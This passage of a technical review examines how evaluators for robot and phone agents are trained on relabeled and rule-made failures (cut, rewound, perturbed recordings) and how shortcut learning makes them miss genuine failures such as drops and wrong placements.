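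The design of *CounterAlign* reflects a narrower view of what relabeling can teach. Kondoh and colleagues intend the evaluator they train on relabeled pairs to be coarse and insensitive to small deviations in the robot's actions. To judge whether the movement itself is right, they add a second evaluator, trained to tell expert actions from the policy's own. This design choice does not measure what the first evaluator misses.

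Work on images and captions suggests that a model that scores a whole sentence can miss an error in one part of it. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, took short correct captions and added one plausible but wrong detail. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image and a text match, gave the correct caption the higher score only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. NegCLIP, a version fine-tuned on altered captions, reached 53.8% overall but only 45.5% when the wrong detail was a relation between two things.

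"The gripper lifts the red block" is a half-truth of this sort if the gripper is at the red block but not holding it. Kargi and colleagues blame training that aligns images with full captions without checking the individual parts. When they added training that contrasted each part of a caption with an altered version of that part, the score rose to 76.4%, and to 79.2% for relations. The new model was also better than the others at ranking a caption with a correct addition above the short caption and one with a wrong addition below it, so the improvement was not only a preference for shorter captions. Labels on whole instructions give an evaluator no separate signal for "red" and "lifted". The parallel is loose because CLIP encodes image and text separately, while PaliGemma 2 processes them together.

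### Whether pretraining already favors the right rule

A defender of relabeling can accept that the data fit both rules but argue that this matters little, because pretraining influences which rule a vision-language model learns. The model was pretrained on an enormous number of captioned images, some showing people holding cups and others showing cups on tables. Even if completion never varies in the demonstrations, something like it varied in pretraining. The model may therefore already associate "lift" with an object in the air, and a little training on mismatched instructions might be enough to make it apply that knowledge.

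Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, provide some evidence for this. They used CLIP models, without further training, to reward agents in a simulated house. The reward compares the agent's view with the goal and with a fixed set of other goals, and the agent is rewarded if the goal's share of the total is above a threshold. Although this is matching in the second sense, "better than the alternatives", the agents' true success on held-out tasks rose as they learned to find, lift and place objects for this reward. Their true success stayed below what the reward indicated. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

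Other results are less favorable. PaliGemma 2 started near chance on the relabeled pairs, and GPT-4o got only 58% right with one camera view. Grislain and colleagues suggest that PaliGemma 2 did badly because it was pretrained mainly on still photographs of real scenes, while their test shows simulated motion. The model might still have had a usable concept of lifting that its answers did not reveal.

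The knowledge that pretraining supplies may also favor the wrong rule. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 CLIP models on pairs of captions that differ in one element. The largest OpenAI model picked the true caption 94% of the time when the false one named a different object, but 71% of the time when it gave a different relation. In the two-block example, the touch rule depends mostly on identifying the object, while the lift rule also requires the relation between gripper and block. Current models are much stronger than the ones tested, and the argument from pretraining probably becomes more convincing as base models improve. But then pretraining deserves more of the credit for catching a missed grasp, and the relabeled pairs deserve less.

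### Wording that gives the label away

An evaluator can also fit the training data without comparing the video with the instruction at all. Let q(g) be the frequency of an instruction among the relabeled pairs, averaged over all recordings. The best evaluator that sees only the text has

log-odds = log p(g) − log q(g)

With random swaps the two frequencies are equal, so an evaluator can't learn from the text alone whether an instruction is a negative. This is also roughly true of same-category swaps in CALVIN, where each task has about the same number of demonstrations. It is not generally true when a language model writes the wrong instructions. If phrases like "with its stem pointing up" appear in 5% of the written negatives and 0.1% of the true instructions (invented figures), the odds are 50 to 1 that an instruction with such a phrase is a negative, whatever the robot did.

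Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by having the same small language model correct the original instructions and write the new ones. This should make their grammar and style more alike, but the new instructions may still contain kinds of requirements that people rarely ask for.

Researchers on image-text models encountered this problem a few years earlier. They had made false captions by using rules to swap or replace words, which produced sentences like "The grass is eating the horse." Hsieh and colleagues scored the captions with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. Without access to the images, these models beat the best CLIP models on 9 of 10 benchmark tasks.

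The flaw also exaggerated the benefits of training on altered captions, often called *hard negatives*. On false captions made by replacing a word, CLIP scored 77% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on negatives of the same type. Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a benchmark with fluent false captions written by ChatGPT, and selected examples so that neither plausibility nor grammar predicted the answer. On its replaced-word captions, the same two models scored 85% and 88%, so the gain fell from 17 points to between 3 and 4.

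Even the repaired benchmark, SugarCrepe, still had clues in its text that helped models pick the true caption without seeing the image. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a text-only model on captions from the same source as SugarCrepe's true captions. It averaged 82.3%, against 72.9% for CLIP, which also saw the images. The grammar model used as a filter scored near chance, as intended, but another language model reached 79.5%. Filtering with one model removes only the clues that model can use. The paper recommends taking true and false captions from a single source. Swapping recorded instructions does this, but writing new ones does not.

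The control is an evaluator that sees only the text. It has to be trained, because an untrained one can miss patterns in the text that help predict the answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. Without training, a text-only model scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, and 24% on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had selected questions that require an image. The two seemed equally hard to answer from text alone. Brown and colleagues then divided each test set into parts and scored the model on each part after training it on the text and answers of the other parts. Its score rose to 39% on VSI-Bench and 29.5% on MMStar.

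The same procedure works for relabeled data:

1. Remove the videos and keep each instruction with its label.
2. Divide the pairs into five parts, keeping all instructions for one recording in the same part.
3. Train a language model on four parts and have it predict the labels in the fifth. Repeat until each part has had its turn.
4. Compare the balanced accuracy with 0.50.

A score well above 0.50 shows that the shortcut is available, but not that a particular evaluator uses it. Brown and colleagues have evidence that models do use such shortcuts. They fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

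### Rejecting whatever looks unfamiliar

An evaluator that uses both the video and the instruction can still learn the wrong rule, such as accepting a pair only if it resembles a true pair from training. This rule fits the relabeled data perfectly. It correctly rejects a video in which the pepper ends up on the floor, because no training video showed that. But it also rejects a video in which the pepper lands in the pot, if the evaluator has never seen that kitchen.

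Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, found a similar effect in captions. If every altered caption in training is false, a model can succeed by detecting alterations without working out whether the meaning changed. They tested this with *hard positives*, small changes that leave a caption true, such as "near" for "next to". DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on altered captions, ranked the original caption above a false one 88% of the time. When the hard positive also had to rank above the false caption, its score fell to 49%. Plain CLIP fell less, from 62% to 47%, and people scored 97%.

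The fine-tuned model gave lower scores to all kinds of captions, including correct ones. It scored harmless rewordings slightly lower on average than false captions (0.131 versus 0.134), and its score for the original captions dropped to 0.160, from 0.234 with CLIP. Fine-tuning also made the model misrank some captions that CLIP had ranked correctly. This matters for the reply about pretraining, because training on relabeled pairs could damage knowledge that the base model already had.

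Training on hard positives as well as hard negatives helped somewhat, raising the stricter measure on replaced words from 55.7% to 58.0%. But the benefit was narrow, because a model trained with swapped-word examples alone scored 51.6% on replaced words. Oversensitivity learned from one kind of change did carry over to the other. This suggests that an agent evaluator's training examples of harmless variation have to cover the kinds of variation it will encounter.

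The control for text is to reword true instructions and check whether the evaluator still accepts them. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SugarCrepe++, a benchmark built on this idea, in which two differently worded true captions must both score above the false one. The corresponding control for trajectories is a set of successes from new settings, with different rooms, objects, cameras or ways of doing the task. The two-block example shows why ordinary successes are not enough. The last column uses 50 successes from a new room in place of the familiar ones.

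| What the evaluator accepts | Fits the relabeled data? | Balanced accuracy, familiar successes | Balanced accuracy, successes in a new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named block touched | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Named block touched and lifted | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pair resembles a true training pair | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The second and third rules get different scores only when the test includes successes that look new. A test that contains only failures therefore cannot distinguish them, and the simulated test in which Grislain and colleagues' evaluator rejected most control errors contained only failures.

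They did run one test with successes from a new setting. After training only on simulated pairs, their evaluator judged 276 pairs from real robots, half of them true and half relabeled. The published precision and recall with two camera views imply that the untrained base model accepted 75% of the successes and 72% of the failures, so it could hardly tell them apart. The trained evaluator accepted 32% of the successes and 8% of the failures. Some of what it learned carried over, since it accepted successes four times as often as failures, but it also rejected two thirds of the real successes. When they trained the evaluator's final classification layers on real pairs instead, it accepted 70% of the successes and 21% of the failures.

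## Failures made by rule: cutting, reversing and perturbing a success

A video of a robot lifting a red block includes a moment when the gripper has touched the block but not yet lifted it. Cutting the video there and keeping its instruction, "lift red", produces a failure in which the robot went for the right block. Relabeled negatives could not separate touching from lifting in the two-block example, because every recording ended with a block in the air. Rule-based corruption can separate them with almost no effort. But an evaluator trained on such failures may learn to recognize the procedure that made them, which would not help it catch failures that arose in other ways.

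### Cutting the recording short

Lee and colleagues cut each successful video at a few preset fractions of its length (early, middle and late) and keep the original instruction. Each shortened video gets a grade from 1 to 4, which should depend on the state in which the video ends, not on its length. A pepper video that stops before the gripper reaches the pepper gets a 1, and one that stops with the pepper hanging above the pot might get a 3. GPT-5 mini checks every grade against the scale, as it does for relabeled pairs, and rejects those that don't fit.

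The check matters most for late cuts. If the pepper is already in the pot and the arm is only withdrawing when the video is cut, the task is already done. Labeling that video a failure would teach the evaluator to reject a success.

Cut videos may allow a different shortcut from relabeled ones, because an evaluator may be able to infer the label from the video alone. It could learn to reject any video that ends while the arm is still moving, whatever the robot was supposed to do. Even when trained on both kinds of negative, it could learn to reject an attempt if the instruction belongs to another task or if the arm is still moving at the end.

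That rule would accept many genuine failures. For example, a robot that drops the pepper beside the pot, opens its gripper and returns to its resting position would pass, because it has handled the right object and stopped moving. In a cut recording, by contrast, the robot is on course to succeed and fails only because the video ends. When Lee and colleagues left the cut videos out of training, the error rose across their benchmark, which itself contains cut videos, but hardly changed on real rollouts.

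### Playing the recording backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train an evaluator that scores progress frame by frame. Let R(t) be its score after the first t frames of a demonstration that has T frames. The score should rise evenly from near 0 to 1, so the first part of the loss is

L_match = Σ (R(t) − t/T)²

summed over all frames. The second part uses relabeled negatives. The evaluator receives a video of some other task under the same instruction, and its score R′(t) should stay at zero:

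L_mismatch = Σ R′(t)²

The third part rewinds. The method picks a random frame i, plays the video forwards up to it, then plays k frames backwards and discards the rest. With R(i, s) as the score after i frames forwards and s frames backwards, the loss is

L_rewind = Σ (R(t) − t/T)² + Σ (R(i, s) − (i − s)/T)²

where the first sum runs over t from 1 to i and the second over s from 1 to k. Training minimizes the total of all three parts.

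If the method plays a ten-frame demonstration up to frame 6 and then rewinds by three frames, the evaluator receives frames 1 to 6, then 5, 4 and 3. Its targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

An evaluator can't match the falling targets by tracking elapsed time alone. In an unaltered demonstration, elapsed time predicts progress almost perfectly, but in the rewound example the ninth frame has a target of 0.3, where elapsed time would suggest 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also mark the position of the first frame only, because a network that received every frame's position could read progress from it. Liang and colleagues describe a later method, World Value Models, that also repeats frames, so that the target stays flat when the robot stalls.

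However, each rewound frame keeps the target it had in the original. An evaluator could fit all the targets for matching videos by looking only at the latest frame and judging how far along a successful demonstration it belongs. Rewinding can therefore teach that returning to an earlier state loses progress, without teaching anything about states that no successful demonstration passes through.

A dropped object usually ends up in such a state. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot reaches for a cup, and rewinding the video just after the grasp makes the robot appear to have grasped the cup and dropped it. This looks realistic if the cup is still standing on the table when the gripper opens. But if the robot has already lifted the cup, the rewound video shows the gripper lowering it gently to the exact spot where it started. A dropped cup falls faster than the arm moves, may tip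 over or roll, and leaves the gripper empty in the air. The mismatch is even greater for pouring, since rewound nuts fly back up into their container, while spilled nuts lie on the table.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rewound sequences are physically implausible, but argue that the evaluator's scores for them shouldn't matter because such sequences won't occur in use. That is a good answer to the worry that impossible videos do harm, but it doesn't address the slip, which does occur in use and has no counterpart in the training data.

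Tian and colleagues generalize the objection, arguing that perturbed successes cannot faithfully represent *closed-loop* failures, in which the policy reacts to a situation created by its own earlier mistake. For example, a robot that has knocked over a cup may chase it across the table, and no part of a clean demonstration looks like that, whether played forward or backward. In one of their real videos, the score from a version of ReWiND that they retrained on Open X-Embodiment kept rising while the robot spilled nuts beside the plate.

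The method's success at training policies is also only indirect evidence about catching failures. ReWiND improved a real two-armed robot's success rate fivefold, but a person told the learning algorithm when an attempt had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success with a threshold on the evaluator's score, but rejected the idea because the range of scores varied too much between new tasks.

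Reversing a success can also produce another success. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) swaps the first and last images of a successful recording and rewrites the instruction to match, so that "open drawer" becomes "close drawer". This produced about 20% more successes. It works because the evaluator is given only images of the scene before and after each step, and an open drawer looks the same however it came to be open.

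### Perturbing the movements in simulation

Cutting and rewinding only rearrange frames already recorded, so showing a pepper on the floor requires a new recording, which a simulator can make easily. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) introduces FailGen, a program that takes a scripted success, changes one thing in the script and runs it again. The script is a series of *keyframes*, the positions that the gripper must pass through, and FailGen can change it in seven ways.

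| Failure | What FailGen does |
|---|---|
| No grasp | Omits the command that closes the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after it has grasped the object |
| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe sideways, forwards or up |
| Wrong rotation | Tilts or turns the gripper by the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | Prevents a turn that the task needs |
| Wrong order | Runs keyframes out of sequence, such as carrying a cube to a drawer before opening it |
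| Wrong object | Applies the movements meant for one object to another |

Only the wrong-object failure resembles a relabeled negative. Five of the others are errors of movement, which relabeling can't produce. The simulator also computes the consequences, so a slipping cup falls and comes to rest somewhere new. The simulator's own test of task success supplies the labels, much as a program did in Hindsight Experience Replay.

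FailGen produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. AHA, the evaluator trained on them, judges whether a step succeeded and, if not, explains why. The table compares the accuracy of AHA's yes-or-no answers with that of GPT-4o, which received five worked examples in its prompt.

| Test set | Source of the failures | AHA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same simulator | FailGen | 70.2% | 61.1% |
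| ManiSkill-Fail, another simulator | FailGen | 100% | 97.1% |
| RoboFail | A real robot arm | 64.3% | 57.1% |

AHA made no mistakes in an unfamiliar simulator when the same program generated the failures, but it got about a third of the cases wrong on a real robot. The change from simulated to real images could explain much of that drop, as could the change in how the failures arose. RoboFail isn't a pure test of genuine failures because, according to Pacaud and colleagues, people produced its failures by steering the robot.

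The perfect score also calls for caution. Duan and colleagues report plain accuracy and describe their training data as failures. Three of the untrained models scored exactly 0% on RoboFail. On a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, a model that always answered "yes" would get 50%, so either these models rarely gave a usable answer or the test consists almost entirely of failures. In the second case, part of AHA's advantage could come from a tendency to answer "no".

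Duan and colleagues acknowledge AHA's main limitation, which is that its explanations stay close to the types of failure it was trained on. They suggest running trained policies in simulation and collecting their failures. This would replace rule-based corruption with genuine, though still simulated, failures.

### Bad plans and real recordings

Pacaud and colleagues extend the approach to plans and to real video. Before the robot moves, their evaluator, Guardian, receives the task, a proposed list of steps and an image of the scene, and judges whether the plan is right. After each step, it checks the robot's work by comparing images from before and after.

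Bad plans are easy to make because they are text. A language model changes one object or one destination in a correct plan, and simple rules swap, delete or insert steps. The procedure for making bad executions in simulation resembles FailGen's and produces four types of failure: the gripper doesn't close, it closes in slightly the wrong place, it handles the wrong object, or it leaves the right object in the wrong state or position.

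Real recordings can't be rerun with a different movement. Pacaud and colleagues considered altering the images with an image-editing model but judged such models physically unreliable. Instead, they either change the instruction, which makes a relabeled negative, or replace the last image with a copy of the first, so that nothing appears to happen. The second method amounts to cutting the recording at its first frame. Their real-image training data therefore contain no missed grasps or dropped objects.

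They then trained the same base model on each half of the data separately and on both halves together. UR5-Fail and RoboVQA are further sets of real recordings. Where a test includes both plans and executions, the figure is the average of the two accuracies.

| Trained on | Simulated test | Altered real recordings | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 69% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
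| Simulated failures | 82% | 70% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings | 65% | 86% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on either half of the data alone, simulated or real, raised accuracy by 17 points on tests made the same way and by at most one point on tests made the other way. Training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy on RoboVQA by nine points. Training on both halves improved results on all three outside tests by 10 to 13 points. This may be because the simulated half supplied errors of movement and the real half supplied realistic images. The gain may also come from the amount of data, since the combined set is larger than either half and accuracy rose steadily as data was added.

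UR5-Fail contains both constructed and genuine failures. Its bad plans come from the same generator as the training data, while its bad executions come from a policy running on a real robot arm and were labeled by hand. Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter model with specialized training, scored 89% on the plans to GPT-4o's 85%, but only matched GPT-4o on the executions, where both scored 77%.

A trial on the robot gives stronger evidence that the training was useful. Guardian monitored a policy carrying out three tasks and triggered a retry whenever it detected a failure. The policy succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without an evaluator, 28 with the untrained base model and 44 with Guardian. When people interfered by moving or swapping objects, the counts were 9, 25 and 38. The base model helped when people interfered, but under normal conditions it made the policy succeed less often because it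 distinguished successes from failures poorly. Training reduced that problem, though Guardian may still have missed some failures.

Across four test sets, Guardian accepted 91% of successful executions and rejected 76% of failed ones. It caught 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of cases in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong state or place. Most of these cases came from the generator, since the two sets of generated failures supply 2,000 of the 2,293 executions.

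Pacaud and colleagues also checked whether their types of failure are realistic by running a policy on 92 simulated tasks and labeling three failures from each. The mix of types was similar to that in their data. This suggests that the generator makes the right kinds of failure, but two failures of the same type can still look different. A scripted arm that misses a block moves on to its next keyframe as though it were holding the block, while a trained policy may hover, grasp again or push the block away.

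### Corrupting the recordings of phone agents

For agents that operate software, a recording is a series of screenshots and actions, which a program can rearrange as easily as a list. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Genie*, use three procedures on successful recordings from Android phones. One of their test tasks, in which the agent must make a calendar event called "work" end at 7:00 PM, illustrates them:

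- *Early truncation* ends the recording at an intermediate step. The agent has set the time, for example, but not saved the event.
- *Cross-task substitution* replaces some steps with steps from another task in the same app. The agent opens the event called "work" and then fills in the form for a new event.
- *Redundant continuation* adds steps after the task is complete. The agent saves the event and then goes on tapping.

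The evaluator treats "task complete" as an action and judges whether it is right given everything before it. Truncation therefore gives the evaluator examples of an agent declaring itself finished too soon, which cutting a robot video doesn't. These examples are close to the genuine failure of an agent that stops at the payment page and reports a purchase. They don't include mistakes in earlier steps, because every step before the cut is correct.

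Labeling redundant continuation as failure teaches evaluators a convention about stopping more than a fact about the outcome. If the extra taps change nothing, the event still ends at 7:00 PM, and an evaluator that judged only the final state should accept the attempt. Reusing these labels makes sense only if one counts not stopping as a failure.

The evaluator's F1 score for whole trajectories (which combines precision with the share of cases found) was 82.1%, against 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58.9% for the base model. But the same three procedures produced most of the failures in the test. The total of 1,050 test pairs implies that 400 of the 450 failed trajectories were altered successes and only 50 were an agent's own failures. An evaluator that missed all 50 could still catch 89% of the failures.

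In their ablation experiments, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of screenshots, trained separate models for steps and whole tasks, and removed the history of earlier steps, which cut the trajectory score to 60.5%. They report no version without the corrupted trajectories, so the experiments don't show how much the corruption contributed or which of the three procedures mattered.

### Learning the trace of the procedure

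Every procedure leaves marks in the data that are unrelated to failure. When Pacaud and colleagues copy the first image over the last, the two match in every pixel, which never happens with photographs taken before and after a real attempt. An evaluator could catch all of these negatives by checking whether the images are identical. Guardian caught 96% of failures with no progress, its best result for any type of execution failure. It may have done so by detecting identical images or by recognizing an untouched scene, which is also easy.

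A direct test is to put the same mark on a success. Every example in the last column below is still a success, so an evaluator that rejects one has probably learned to detect the mark.

| Procedure | Mark it can leave | A success with a similar mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | The video ends while the arm is moving | Cut the video after the pepper is in the pot but before the arm has withdrawn |
| Rewinding | Movements run exactly backwards | Rewind a few frames, then play forwards to the end |
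| Copying the first image | Two identical images | Use the instruction "leave the drawer closed" for a drawer that was closed all along |
| Substituting steps | The screen changes without an action that explains it | Delete a harmless step, such as scrolling down and back |
| Perturbing in simulation | The arm moves to slightly unusual positions | Keep a perturbation that was too small to make the task fail |

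These examples are the trajectory equivalent of Kamath and colleagues' hard positives for captions. They take little extra work, since the program that makes the negatives can make them too. FailGen already uses the simulator to find which changes cause a failure, and the harmless changes can serve as the examples in the last row. Training on these examples would also make the marks less useful as clues.

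Another control trains a small classifier on the suspected marks alone, such as the video's length, the amount of movement in its last second and the difference between its first and last images. If that classifier predicts the labels well, an evaluator could use the same marks as a shortcut, as with the text-only control for rewritten instructions. Researchers can also leave the failures made by one procedure out of training and test on them. The comparison of Guardian's two halves comes close to this and showed almost no transfer, although the switch between simulated and real images makes the cause uncertain.

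An evaluator could pass all of these tests and still miss genuine failures, because genuine failures contain events that no procedure produced. Only a test on genuine failures can show whether it misses them.

### What happened with code and summaries

Researchers in other fields had already trained detectors on manufactured errors and tested them on real ones. To train programs that find bugs in code, they usually took correct code and had a program insert bugs into it. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that such detectors often scored above 90% on test sets made the same way. When they scanned real software repositories, fewer than 10% of their warnings pointed to real bugs. The paper attributes the difference to a mismatch between inserted and real bugs.

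Bugs are also much rarer in real code than in a test set, so those two numbers don't prove that real bugs differ in kind from inserted ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct places, and 1% of places have a bug. Among 10,000 places, it would raise 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so about 8% of its warnings would be right even if real bugs looked exactly like inserted ones. The same effect lowers an agent evaluator's precision when the policy rarely succeeds.

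Work on summaries shows more clearly how a procedure limits the kinds of error in the data. To train models that keep summaries true to their source, researchers made false summaries by swapping names. *CLIFF* (2021) gives the example of a summary about an owl found emaciated in Flintshire, which becomes false when "Flintshire" is replaced with "Bettisfield", another place in the same article. This swap is like changing "red block" to "blue block", and it covers an error that summarizing systems do make. But it can only misuse names that the article contains, so it can't reproduce the errors in which those systems invent things.

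*CLIFF* therefore also blanks out part of the true summary and has a language model fill the gap. In the example, the model places the owl in "a field in South Yorkshire". *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compares swaps with a related method that has a model paraphrase a correct summary and takes errors from the tenth-best version. The paper argues that these errors resemble a generating model's real mistakes more closely than swaps do. However, the labels are less certain, because the method assumes that new information in a low-ranked paraphrase is false. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to run a weak policy and keep the failures, as Duan and colleagues suggest, but someone then has to judge the results.

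### Made failures first, genuine failures second

The paper on bug detectors kept its inserted bugs but changed the order of training, so that a detector learned first from inserted bugs, which can be made in any quantity, and then from a set of real ones. For the three types of bug the paper studied, detectors trained in these two phases performed well on a test set built to match real bugs and on current open-source code. The first phase adapts the model to finding bugs, and the second moves it toward the bugs programmers write.

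Xiao and colleagues followed a similar order with phone agents. They trained their evaluator first on 458,000 examples from existing recordings, including the corrupted trajectories, and then on 59,000 judgments of steps their agent took while attempting tasks. Over three rounds of this second stage, the evaluator's accuracy on single steps rose from 68.2% to 79.6%, with the largest gain in the first round. The labels for the new steps came partly from the evaluator's own verdicts on how attempts ended, so this training could also have reinforced some of its mistakes. The accuracy figures cover only single steps, whereas the corrupted trajectories were meant to teach the evaluator to judge whole trajectories.

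*OSReward* (2026), a more recent project for computer-use agents, used genuine failures from the start. Its developers deliberately collected a surplus of failed attempts for the training set, OS-Shepherd-100K, and used several judges to screen out runs that failed only because something in the environment blocked the agent. The base model had accepted almost every run, and a first stage of training on this set mostly corrected that. Even with so many genuine failures in the training set, most of the remaining errors were false successes, the most harmful kind, and the developers added a stage of reinforcement learning on those cases.

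## How robots fail in real rollouts

The failures in RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues' set of 1,117 real-robot videos, happened while trained policies attempted 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, and were not generated by a rule. Many of the videos show the same attempts, because up to three cameras recorded each attempt and some videos pair part of an attempt with a narrower instruction. The published shares imply fewer than 220 separate attempts.

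### Kinds of failure

Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot met, missed or lost each requirement of the task. A program turned these marks into a *task-state score* from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (everything achieved). Liang and colleagues then built four test suites around cases that evaluators could easily misjudge: an action that doesn't have its intended effect, a wrong object or destination, a requirement met and then lost, and an outcome that the camera doesn't show. Partial completion occurs throughout the benchmark. The table shows one attempt of each kind, with scores from some of the nine evaluators they plotted.

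| Kind | What the robot did | What evaluators did |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without its effect | Made a watering motion, but the plant got no water | Six of nine kept or raised their score |
| Wrong destination | Released a product into the wrong basket | Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress |
| Achievement later lost | Put a book on its shelf, then swept book and shelf off the table | Five of nine dropped to almost zero, and two ended higher than before |
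| Partial completion | Got two flowers to stay in a vase after three failed tries, ending at 0.5 | Two evaluators ended near 0.5, and two others rose through every failed try |
| Outcome not shown | Put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it, while the wrist camera faced the drawer's front | Claude Opus 5.5 gave 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera |

The robot succeeded in the last example, so the blocked view led to a false alarm. The same view could also hide a failure, such as a robot missing the drawer it was trying to open.

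Some failures fit two of these kinds. *LaST0* (2026), which presents a robot policy, describes an arm that wiped a whiteboard with the eraser held slightly too high, so part of the pattern remained. This could count as motion without its full effect or as partial completion.

Relabeled negatives most resemble the wrong-basket case. If a robot puts a product in the left basket and the new instruction names the right basket, the video looks much like a robot choosing the wrong basket. Liang and colleagues see less resemblance, arguing that changed instructions teach an evaluator to recognize which task a video shows, whereas a wrong destination changes only one relation in the scene. That fairly describes instructions drawn at random, but Lee and colleagues' shelf instruction for the pepper video also changes only one relation. Another of their instructions, to put five vegetables in the pot,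 resembles partial completion when paired with a video of one pepper. Relabeling a clean demonstration does not produce any failure like the dry plant or the fallen shelf.

### How often each kind occurs

Liang and colleagues sampled the task-state score once per second. It changed 17,381 times across the videos, and 1,702 of those changes were falls.

| Cause of the fall | Falls | Share |
|---|---|---|
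| A failed attempt ended | 863 | 50.7% |
| The robot dropped an object or failed to release it properly | 704 | 41.4% |
| The robot lost something it had achieved | 66 | 3.9% |
| The robot placed an object at a wrong destination | 54 | 3.2% |
| The robot completed an action without its effect | 15 | 0.9% |

The first row is large partly because the score rises provisionally while the robot attempts something and drops back if the attempt fails, even if nothing physical was lost.

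These shares are only a rough guide to how often robots fail in each way. One accident can count several times because several cameras recorded it, and all 66 losses of an achievement come from seven attempts. Liang and colleagues also selected attempts to fill their suites, and they expect a random sample to contain few examples of the three rarer causes. Counting falls in score could also understate how often robots go for the wrong object, because a robot that does so from the start may never earn any credit to lose.

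A second count also shows mostly control errors. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on four tasks with a low-cost robot arm, making 320 attempts in total. Their per-task results add up to 181 failures. Unstable grasps and loops in which the robot repeated an action without making progress each occurred in 171 of these. In 130, the policy carried on as if the scene were in a different state, for example by moving to the box after a failed grasp. Poor alignment occurred in 17. Yu and Qiu write that they assigned each failure one main cause, but the counts clearly overlap.

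In Yu and Qiu's color-sorting task, choosing the wrong object counted as a failure, and no policy succeeded more than 10% of the time. But they have no separate category for that error, so their study can't show how rare it is. Their cheap arm is also imprecise, which probably makes bad grasps more common than they would be on better hardware. Still, both counts suggest that robots mostly fail while attempting the right thing, and relabeled negatives contain no examples of such failures.

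The cause of such a failure can be hard to identify. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested evaluators on 400 human-labeled single robot actions, 264 of them failures. Frontier models judged fairly well whether an action had succeeded, but they were worse at identifying the physical cause of a failure. GPT-6 Astra did best at both. However, it marked most actions as unverifiable when it wasn't told what the action was meant to achieve, because the same motion can be an incomplete reach, a missed alignment or a failed grasp. An evaluator that receives only the instruction for the whole task has to infer the aim of each action.

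### Noticing a setback

Liang and colleagues tested whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the task state from one second to the next. No evaluator reliably tracked drops in the task state. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score for drops, 0.366. Given the whole video, it caught 24% of the drops, and 74% of the drops it reported were real. Given only two successive images at a time, it caught 36%, but only 33% of its reports were right. The best specialized single-camera evaluator, VLAC-Cut, had an F1 score of 0.272.

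Most specialized evaluators reported too many falls. The median one reported a fall 25% of the time when the task state was rising. An evaluator that often reports falls catches some by chance, so Liang and colleagues compare the share of each kind of fall it catches with how often it reports falls overall.

By this measure, every general-purpose model could detect drops. Each caught falls after a drop or failed release 10 to 36 percentage points more often than it caught falls overall. For wrong destinations the margin was at most 4 points, so these models barely detected the errors. Some specialized evaluators did better on these errors, with Robometer and VLAC-2B 19 points above their overall rates, but none caught more than half of these falls. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination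 against the instruction.

Relabeled negatives are useful because they are meant to train that check, but the mistake they target caused only 54 of the 1,702 falls. RoboReward was trained partly on relabeled negatives, and its F1 for falls on the wrong-object and wrong-destination suite was 0.038. This is weak evidence against relabeling because the scores RoboReward assigned rarely fell for any reason.

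### Why RoboReward can filter well and still miss falls

Liang and colleagues tested the 4B version of RoboReward. It caught 4.4% of falls, and its F1 score for them, 0.072, was the lowest of any specialized evaluator. Yet when they ranked whole attempts by its final score and kept the top tenth, 93% of those attempts were fully complete, compared with 47% for a random selection.

The two tests measure different properties of the score. Suppose two robots try to put a pepper in a pot, and each holds it above the pot. One places it inside and the other drops it beside the pot. An evaluator might grade the successful attempt 1, 3 and 5 in turn, and the failed one 1, 3 and 3. The failed attempt's last grade should have been lower than 3, so the evaluator missed the only decline in either attempt. But it still gave the successful attempt a higher final grade, so it ranked the two correctly.

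RoboReward's scale has only five grades, so its score is likely to stay the same between the steps of a task, even if it can separate good endings from bad ones. Its output did not change during 73% of the changes in task state.

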